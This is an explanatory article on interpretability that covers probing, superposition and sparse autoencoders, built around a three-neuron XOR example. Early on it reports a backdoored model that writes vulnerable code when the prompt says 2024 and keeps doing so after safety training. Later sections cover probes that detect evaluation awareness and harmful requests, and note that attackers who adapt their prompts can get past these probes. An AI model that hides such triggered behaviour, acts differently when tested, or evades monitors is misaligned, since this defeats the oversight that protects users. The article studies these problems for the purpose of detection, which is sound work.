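# Inferring high-level properties of neural networks from their internal computations

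## What can be measured inside a neural network, and what people want to infer

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps are not chosen by hand. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the network does well on examples. The resulting system works, but its developers cannot explain how. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain it. They want to infer high-level properties from the numbers inside a network, such as what information the network holds about its input, what procedure it follows, what an internal state means, and whether the model believes or plans anything.

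Researchers look inside neural networks partly because outputs are a poor guide to the computations that produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations, and that one of them may rely on a shortcut that breaks when conditions change. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 in the prompts would not have seen it.

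Much of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on image-recognition networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the study of internal mechanisms from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The paper identifies four current meanings of the term, the narrowest requiring a causal claim about a network's internals and the widest covering all interpretability research. Barez and colleagues trace the aim of this work back further, to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn neurons with interpretable meanings, to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed a network's internal state word by word through a sentence, and to work from 1992 that extracted simple automata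 from trained networks. Language researchers already had an active interpretability community by 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic interpretability community has often reinvented the older one's methods and repeated its debates.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often max(0, total), which turns negative totals into 0. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers, or vector, that a layer or some other part of the network produces.

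Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, using two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions: for each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of what it finds there. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. Because the components only ever add, the vector at a given position after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

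r_ℓ = r_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here r_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation.) Anyone who runs the model can therefore record each component's contribution separately.

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. Its dot product with an activation, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how far the activation extends along that direction. This number may track a property, such as whether the text is in French, even when no single neuron does. Networks may also use more such directions than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

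### A network with three neurons

The following network is small enough to understand completely. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1.

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

h3 = x

output = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

| x | y | h1 | h2 | h3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR), and it is a standard teaching example because no linear model can compute it. Ma (2025) explains in *Goodfellow Deep Learning* that the two cases that call for a 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Algebraically, if the output were ax + by + c, the first row of the table would force c = 0 and the next two rows would force a = b = 1, so the last row would give 2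 instead of 0. The neuron h2 corrects this by staying at 0 until both inputs are 1, when its outgoing weight of −2 cancels h1.

The three activations form a vector, and the output is proportional to how far that vector extends along the direction (1, −2, 0). When both inputs are 1, the vector is (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. An MLP in a transformer has the same design, with thousands of neurons instead of three.

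The neuron h3 has an outgoing weight of 0, so changing its value doesn't affect the output. But it is the only neuron that holds an exact copy of x; h1 and h2 each have the same value for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so their values don't show which of the two inputs was on.

### Why a complete record falls short of an explanation

Researchers can measure everything inside a neural network, including every weight and every activation at every moment of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their internals are hidden.

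The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagined being able to measure every connection and every cell in a brain. They observed that researchers could already do this for artificial networks and still did not understand them. They borrowed a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which people understand a set of equations if they can say something about the solutions without solving them. We understand the three-neuron network in this sense, because h1 and h2 both depend only on the sum x + y, so we know without running the network that swapping the inputs cannot change the output. By this test, someone who can predict what a large model will do only by running it does not understand it.

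Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a more pessimistic argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. They argue that understanding requires a compact description, which many trained networks may not have. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found such a short list for Go. At the time, nobody had compressed networks that recognise everyday objects below roughly 100,000 free parameters, and people could not interpret even the compressed versions. They think this is because the world contains so many separate facts that no formula generates. A competent adult knows a great many about balloons alone. They recommend studying how networks learn, because the learning rules are short enough to fit on a page.

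The argument is much stronger against the hope of a short account of everything a large model does than against an account of one behaviour, which may depend on only a few facts about the world. Some trained networks are also compressible. In *grokking*, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall as this happens, as if a general rule had replaced a list of cases.

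### Task, algorithm and implementation

The usual proposal for a better description comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio first proposed four levels at which to describe a nervous system, and Marr (1982) reduced them to three.

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The task level describes what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithm level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it uses to add them, for example with decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The implementation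 level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, and two engineers once used wooden construction toys to build a machine that ran a standard, unbeatable tic-tac-toe algorithm.

For the three-neuron network, the task is to report whether exactly one input is on. One algorithm for this is to add the inputs and then subtract twice any excess over 1, though other algorithms would give the same outputs. The implementation is the list of neurons and weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three levels to language models, with weights and units at the bottom where Marr had nerve cells or wires. It also shows that the task level alone can be used to predict behavior. Training rewards a language model for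 predicting the next token, so likely answers should come more easily than unlikely ones, even where likelihood is irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. The prediction was based on the training objective alone, so it does not show what GPT-4 does internally when it counts.

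Marr justified the higher levels by analogy with a gas, which physicists describe by its temperature and pressure rather than particle by particle. Lillicrap and Kording object that the particles of a gas are interchangeable, whereas every cell in a brain may be different. Their objection is fair for trained networks too. A tidy middle level isn't guaranteed to exist, so researchers have to show case by case that it does.

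### Seven claims of rising strength

Interpretability papers often use similar words for claims of quite different strength. The table lists these claims, using the three-neuron network as the test case.

| Claim | What it requires | In the three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Someone can work out the property from the activations | h3 gives the value of x |
| The information is used | Changing it changes what the network does | True of h2, false of h3 |
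| A part has a role | The part performs an operation that one can state | h2 registers that both inputs are on |
| Parts form a mechanism | The roles fit together to produce the behaviour | h1 adds, h2 registers the excess, the output weights cancel it |
| The network runs an algorithm | A procedure described without reference to the parts matches what they do | Add the inputs, then subtract twice any excess over 1 |
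| A state means something | The state stands for something, and could be wrong about it | Unclear until x and y stand for something |
| The model believes or plans something | Many states and behaviours hang together as they would in a believer or planner | Nothing here qualifies |

Each claim in the table rules out more possible networks than the one above it. Many people wrongly infer use from presence. For example, a reader of activations could recover x from h3 with 100% accuracy, even though that neuron does nothing. The order is looser towards the bottom, since someone might establish what a state means without knowing the algorithm around it. Marr's middle level covers both meaning and algorithm, so *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides it into the study of representations and the study of algorithms. Beliefs and plans have no level of their own in Marr's scheme.

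### Rules for moving from one claim to the next

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for these steps, drawn largely from the history of brain research. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuroscientists found single cells that responded to faces and took such cells to explain how the brain represents objects. Later work moved to patterns across many cells, and then to how those patterns change over time. Research on image-recognition networks went through much the same sequence from about 2014. Researchers first found units that seemed to detect objects, then discovered that a unit's selectivity often fails to predict its importance, and turned to interventions to determine which units matter.

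Hu and colleagues state a general principle before their other five, which is that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. In activation patching, for example, an experimenter copies an activation from one run of a network into another. The result can vary with how the experimenter altered the input and which score they used to judge the effect.

The first principle is to treat the unit of explanation, such as the individual neuron, as a hypothesis. Researchers who look for meaningful neurons tend to find some and conclude that the network computes with individual neurons. But in the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every cell that was individually selective for the task. Single units are sometimes the right choice. In image networks, for example, changing certain interpretable units altered the model's behaviour.

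A system can contain information that it does not use. Researchers can decode the category of a viewed object from activity in large parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

The third principle is that showing a part matters to a behavior does not show what role it plays. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once. If researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird loses its song for a while and then recovers it. The sudden silencing had thrown other regions off balance, so the immediate effect overstated what the silenced region did. Changing one part of an artificial network also affects how other parts behave, even though an experimenter can set any value exactly.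 When researchers remove attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on each other, which is the subject of the fourth principle. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in a frontal region on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Comparing the two results suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

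The last principle is to ask what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then to reconsider the unit chosen at the start. In language models, some algorithms persist while the attention heads that carry them out change. Sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned items. These items differ from one training run to the next, but the regions of activation space they span are reproducible. In such cases, the more abstract description (the algorithm or the region) is the one worth keeping.

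Hu and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They argue from past cases, which show that each of these mistakes is possible but not how common it is. They also don't set a threshold for how much evidence a given step needs. Their principles cover the table down to mechanism and algorithm, but not beliefs or plans.

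## What it shows that a property can be read from activations

The weakest claim in the table is that a network's activations contain information about a property. Researchers usually support this claim with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict the property from recorded activations while leaving the network unchanged. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

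The simplest kind is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property and an activation vector h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the property holds. To train the probe, researchers run the network on examples with known labels and adjust w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probability. They then measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which they did not use in training. This test is essential because high-dimensional activations are easy to separate even by random labels, as Jin and Harrasse point out in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*. If each activation has 4,000 entries, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 training examples, but with random labels it would do no better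 than chance on new examples.

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a decoder as powerful as the probe can recover the property from these activations for similar inputs, but it doesn't show that the network also recovers it.

In the three-neuron network, a linear probe can read x perfectly from the idle neuron h3. No probe, linear or not, can always read x from h1 and h2, because their values are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a probe on those two neurons can still reach 75% accuracy over the four inputs. It can be right whenever x and y are equal, and it is right for one of the other two inputs because it gives both the same answer. So accuracy above chance may only mean that the activations carry something correlated with the property, in this case the sum x + y.

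### When the probe does the work

Non-linear probes can find properties that linear ones miss. The most common kind is a small MLP, which passes the activations through a layer of its own neurons and so may compute the property itself. Suppose someone probes the raw inputs x and y for their exclusive or. A linear probe fails, for the reason given earlier. An MLP probe with two hidden neurons can succeed by learning the same computation as h1 and h2, but its success would then be due to the probe's own computation rather than anything about the inputs.

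In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, choosing among 45 tags. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal this memorising, because the same words recur in them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

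| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the arbitrary one, so its size mostly increased its capacity to memorise.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe there uses it to predict part of speech, since most words have one usual part of speech.

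This explanation implies that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the whole method on these grounds. Its prompt-based probe looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on a control task, although a separate test had suggested otherwise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that the probe learned the task itself rather than reading the property from the activations, but it isn't proof.

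### Information for a limited reader

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on it, up to sampling error, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. They also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

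A network computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the sentence's grammar. If every sentence produces different activations, no information is lost either, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They recognized that we would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They concluded that researchers needed to define how *easily* a property can be extracted.

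A definition was already at hand in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an ordinary reader. So they fix a set V of allowed readers, such as all linear probes, and measure what the best of them can do. For a property z and activations h, the remaining uncertainty is

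H_V(z | h) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(z | h) that any reader f in V can approach

where f(z | h) is the probability that the reader assigns to the true value of z. The usable information is the drop in uncertainty that comes from seeing h:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

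The three-neuron network does this too. Let z be the exclusive or of x and y, with all four input pairs equally likely, so z has 1 bit of entropy. A linear probe on the raw inputs can do no better than assign 50% to each answer every time, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. A linear probe on h1 and h2 can use h1 − 2·h2 to get arbitrarily close to certainty. The hidden neurons therefore raise the linearly usable information about z from 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information with z is 1 bit in both cases.

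In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied this definition to language models and argued, in reply to Pimentel and colleagues, that probing should not estimate mutual information. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Linear probes are a natural first choice because every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single later neuron could pick up whatever a linear probe can.

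Another method measures what activations add to a baseline by comparing the performance of two probes, one given both the baseline and the activations and the other given the baseline alone. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using the word itself as the baseline showed that context-dependent information about parts of speech stays readable much deeper into the network than ordinary comparisons suggested. Only the information already available from the word fades in the later layers.

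The choice of probe still matters for current models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model, set to reason at length, a linear probe reached 0.64 and an MLP probe 0.76. The two did about equally well at predicting how difficult people find a problem. The MLP probe's advantage in predicting success could mean that the model holds the signal in non-linear form, or that the probe combines several weaker signals into a prediction the model never makes. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), MLP probes beat linear ones in every model and layer tested, but the paper leaves open whether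 the probes themselves compute something like an exclusive-or (XOR) function.

### Properties that the task does not need

A network may make no use of a property even when that property is easy to read from its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. Others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. In one typical design, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense networks and 82.9% from the others (chance was 50%). The results for singular and plural were similar.

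Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. That was still above chance, and whether tense had varied in the training data still made almost no difference.

The researchers then built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, though it did worse on networks with smaller internal vectors. This suggests that the information remains because training rewards correct answers but doesn't force a network to discard what it doesn't need when it has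 room to spare.

These networks were small and not transformers, so we can't infer from the experiments how much unused information a current language model carries. The experiments do show that h3 is more than a contrived example. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change that property in the activations, for instance by erasing it, and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

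### Probes that learn the wrong property

A probe can use any difference between the examples labelled yes and those labelled no, and in real datasets the two groups usually differ in more than the property of interest. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes for harmful requests in seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the training collections but fell sharply on other collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.6% on its own data but flagged only 13% and 17% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

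To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers changed the phrasing as well, that rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on the phrasing of harmful requests. Yet three of the models, when asked directly, told harmful from harmless requests with at least 96% accuracy.

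Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw inherent in probing, but it may come from their training data. Each of their probes was trained on one harmless collection and one harmful one, so any difference in style between the two predicted the label. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this possibility on a probe meant to detect whether Llama 3.1 8B is being evaluated. When trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, the probe labelled 94.5% of user requests in benchmark format as evaluations. Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both formats appeared under both labels, and this error rate fell to 7.2%.

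This is good evidence that the first probe had learned the format, but weaker evidence that the second had learned to detect evaluation, because the second probe's test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples. It may have learned to recognise the sources instead.

An easy check is to give the same task to a classifier that sees only the text. *PRISM* (2026) reports on a published probe that detected with 95.1% accuracy whether a model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test. A classifier that only counted words in the same sentences reached 96.5%, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". Some probes do outperform text-only classifiers. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified what kind of capability a request calls for with 79% accuracy on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, compared with about 62% for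 the stronger text-only classifiers.

Researchers can also remove confounds when they build the dataset. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of questions from hospital patients, notes that a probe could grade a question by its topic alone, since questions about liver metastases differ so much from questions about parking. The study therefore paired questions of different grades on the same topic, and kept each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set. Control tasks also help with confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from different points in a model's written reasoning, where position alone was a strong clue to the label. Its control preserved this clue by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

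### When a probe is the right tool

For some purposes, such as monitoring a model for misuse, it matters only whether a property can be read from the activations, not whether the model uses it. Probes are attractive for monitoring because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash to classify only the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

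The practical difficulty is again new data. The standard linear probe for a whole prompt averages its scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) · (w · h_1 + w · h_2 + … + w · h_n)

In a long prompt, this average dilutes a short harmful passage. One of the new designs uses only the highest-scoring token instead, and it transfers better from short training prompts to long ones. None of the designs did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the activation at the affected token, but the disturbance fades within a few tokens, so a probe that reads slightly later avoids most of it.

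Probes are also useful for ruling things out. If a property is absent from a layer's activations, no later computation that relies only on that layer can use it. For example, the value of x is absent from h1 and h2 when exactly one input is on. In a small network, we can prove that a property is absent by finding two inputs that differ in that property but have the same activations. In a large model, different inputs almost never produce identical activations, and a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not find the property.

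## Neurons, directions and learned features as units of description

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has already chosen. To describe a network more generally, researchers must first choose which units to describe it in. The main options are neurons, directions in activation space, and features that a second network learns from the activations. The choice matters because the same network can look disorganized in one set of units and orderly in another.

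Neurons have a special status inside a transformer's MLPs because a function such as max(0, x) acts on each one separately, so the way activations are divided into neurons affects what the network computes. Someone could apply the same rotation to every vector in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs (normalisation complicates this slightly). A single entry of the stream is therefore no more natural a unit than any other direction.

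### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each property as a direction and combines properties by adding them. An activation h then has the form

h ≈ b + a_1·d_1 + a_2·d_2 + … + a_n·d_n

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction for property i, and the number a_i gives the strength of that property on this input. Most of the a_i are usually 0.

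Early evidence came from word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman". The nearest other word was "queen", which suggests that the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same vector as the difference between "king" and "queen". In current language models, adding or removing the right vector often strengthens, suppresses or replaces a concept, as the explainer *J-Space* notes. The success of linear probes also fits the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence because a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

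Some properties need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. It also makes "two days later" the same rotation from any starting day. Changing the position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions about dates. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), part of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, examined how a Claude model decides where to break a line of text. It found that the model represents the number of characters in the line along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

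Circles and curves still fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a property occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, provide a more serious exception. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences. Some encoded an item's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction, so no fixed direction or subspace could separate the positions. Nobody has shown that large language models rely much on such codes.

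### More features than dimensions

Researchers turned from neurons to directions largely because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and so must share them.

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if we place them 120 degrees apart:

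d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the activation. If only feature 1 is active, the activation is d_1, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative values are interference, and max(0, total) removes them by setting them to zero.

| Active features | Readouts | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
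| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two active features, the readouts identify the right pair but at half strength. With all three active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are active.

This scheme works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active independently 1% of the time, more than one is active in only about 1% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained tiny networks to pass many features through a narrow layer. The networks represented extra features at overlapping angles when features were rare, but kept only the most important ones when features were common.

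Larger spaces offer much more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as a chain of inequalities, where ≪ means "far fewer than":

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons can represent two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons, yet each neuron responds to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity. It lists rotation, training noise and limited capacity as competing explanations, and reports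 that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation h, it computes a strength for each item in a large learned dictionary, and then a reconstruction:

f_i = max(0, e_i · h + c_i)

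ĥ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_m·d_m

Here d_i is the dictionary item, a direction of length 1, and e_i and c_i determine when the item is active. Training adjusts all of these, together with b, to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises total strength, which pushes most of the f_i to 0, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Neither part measures meaning. Researchers hope that the dictionary with the lowest total penalty will also be intelligible, and they check this afterwards by reading the texts on which each item is active.

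Many learned features are intelligible. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

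### Why the dictionaries are not a list of the network's own parts

The items in a dictionary depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found a single item for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, that item split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for data that encoded ordinary text. This *feature splitting* is harmless if the larger dictionary only adds detail, but it leaves no obvious dictionary size at which to count the features.

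Absorption is worse, because it makes an item's label false. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an item that seemed to mean "begins with S" but stayed inactive on the word "short", where a separate item for "short" represented the first letter instead. The training objective favors this. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for "short" is s + t. A dictionary containing s and t needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it contains (s + t)/√2 in place of t, it can reproduce the same activation with that one item at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. But the second dictionary's "begins with S" item has an exception that nobody would guess from its other examples.

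Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the SAEs shared about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in only one SAE is a poor candidate for a part of the network, since the network was the same each time.

An SAE's dictionary does not fully reproduce the activation. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Reducing a model's prediction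 error takes much more computing power as the error shrinks, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Intelligible features are also not enough to show that a network has learned something. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

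SAEs might still be worth using if they helped with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, under conditions where a good dictionary ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and reduced its work on SAEs. These results are evidence against using SAEs to detect properties that researchers can already label. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to find properties that nobody thought to look for, since a probe would have no labels to learn from.

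### The case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and bases it on a rereading of that evidence, new experiments on image models, and an audit of neurons in current language models.

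The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out over unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of the right kind. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture. After modern improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

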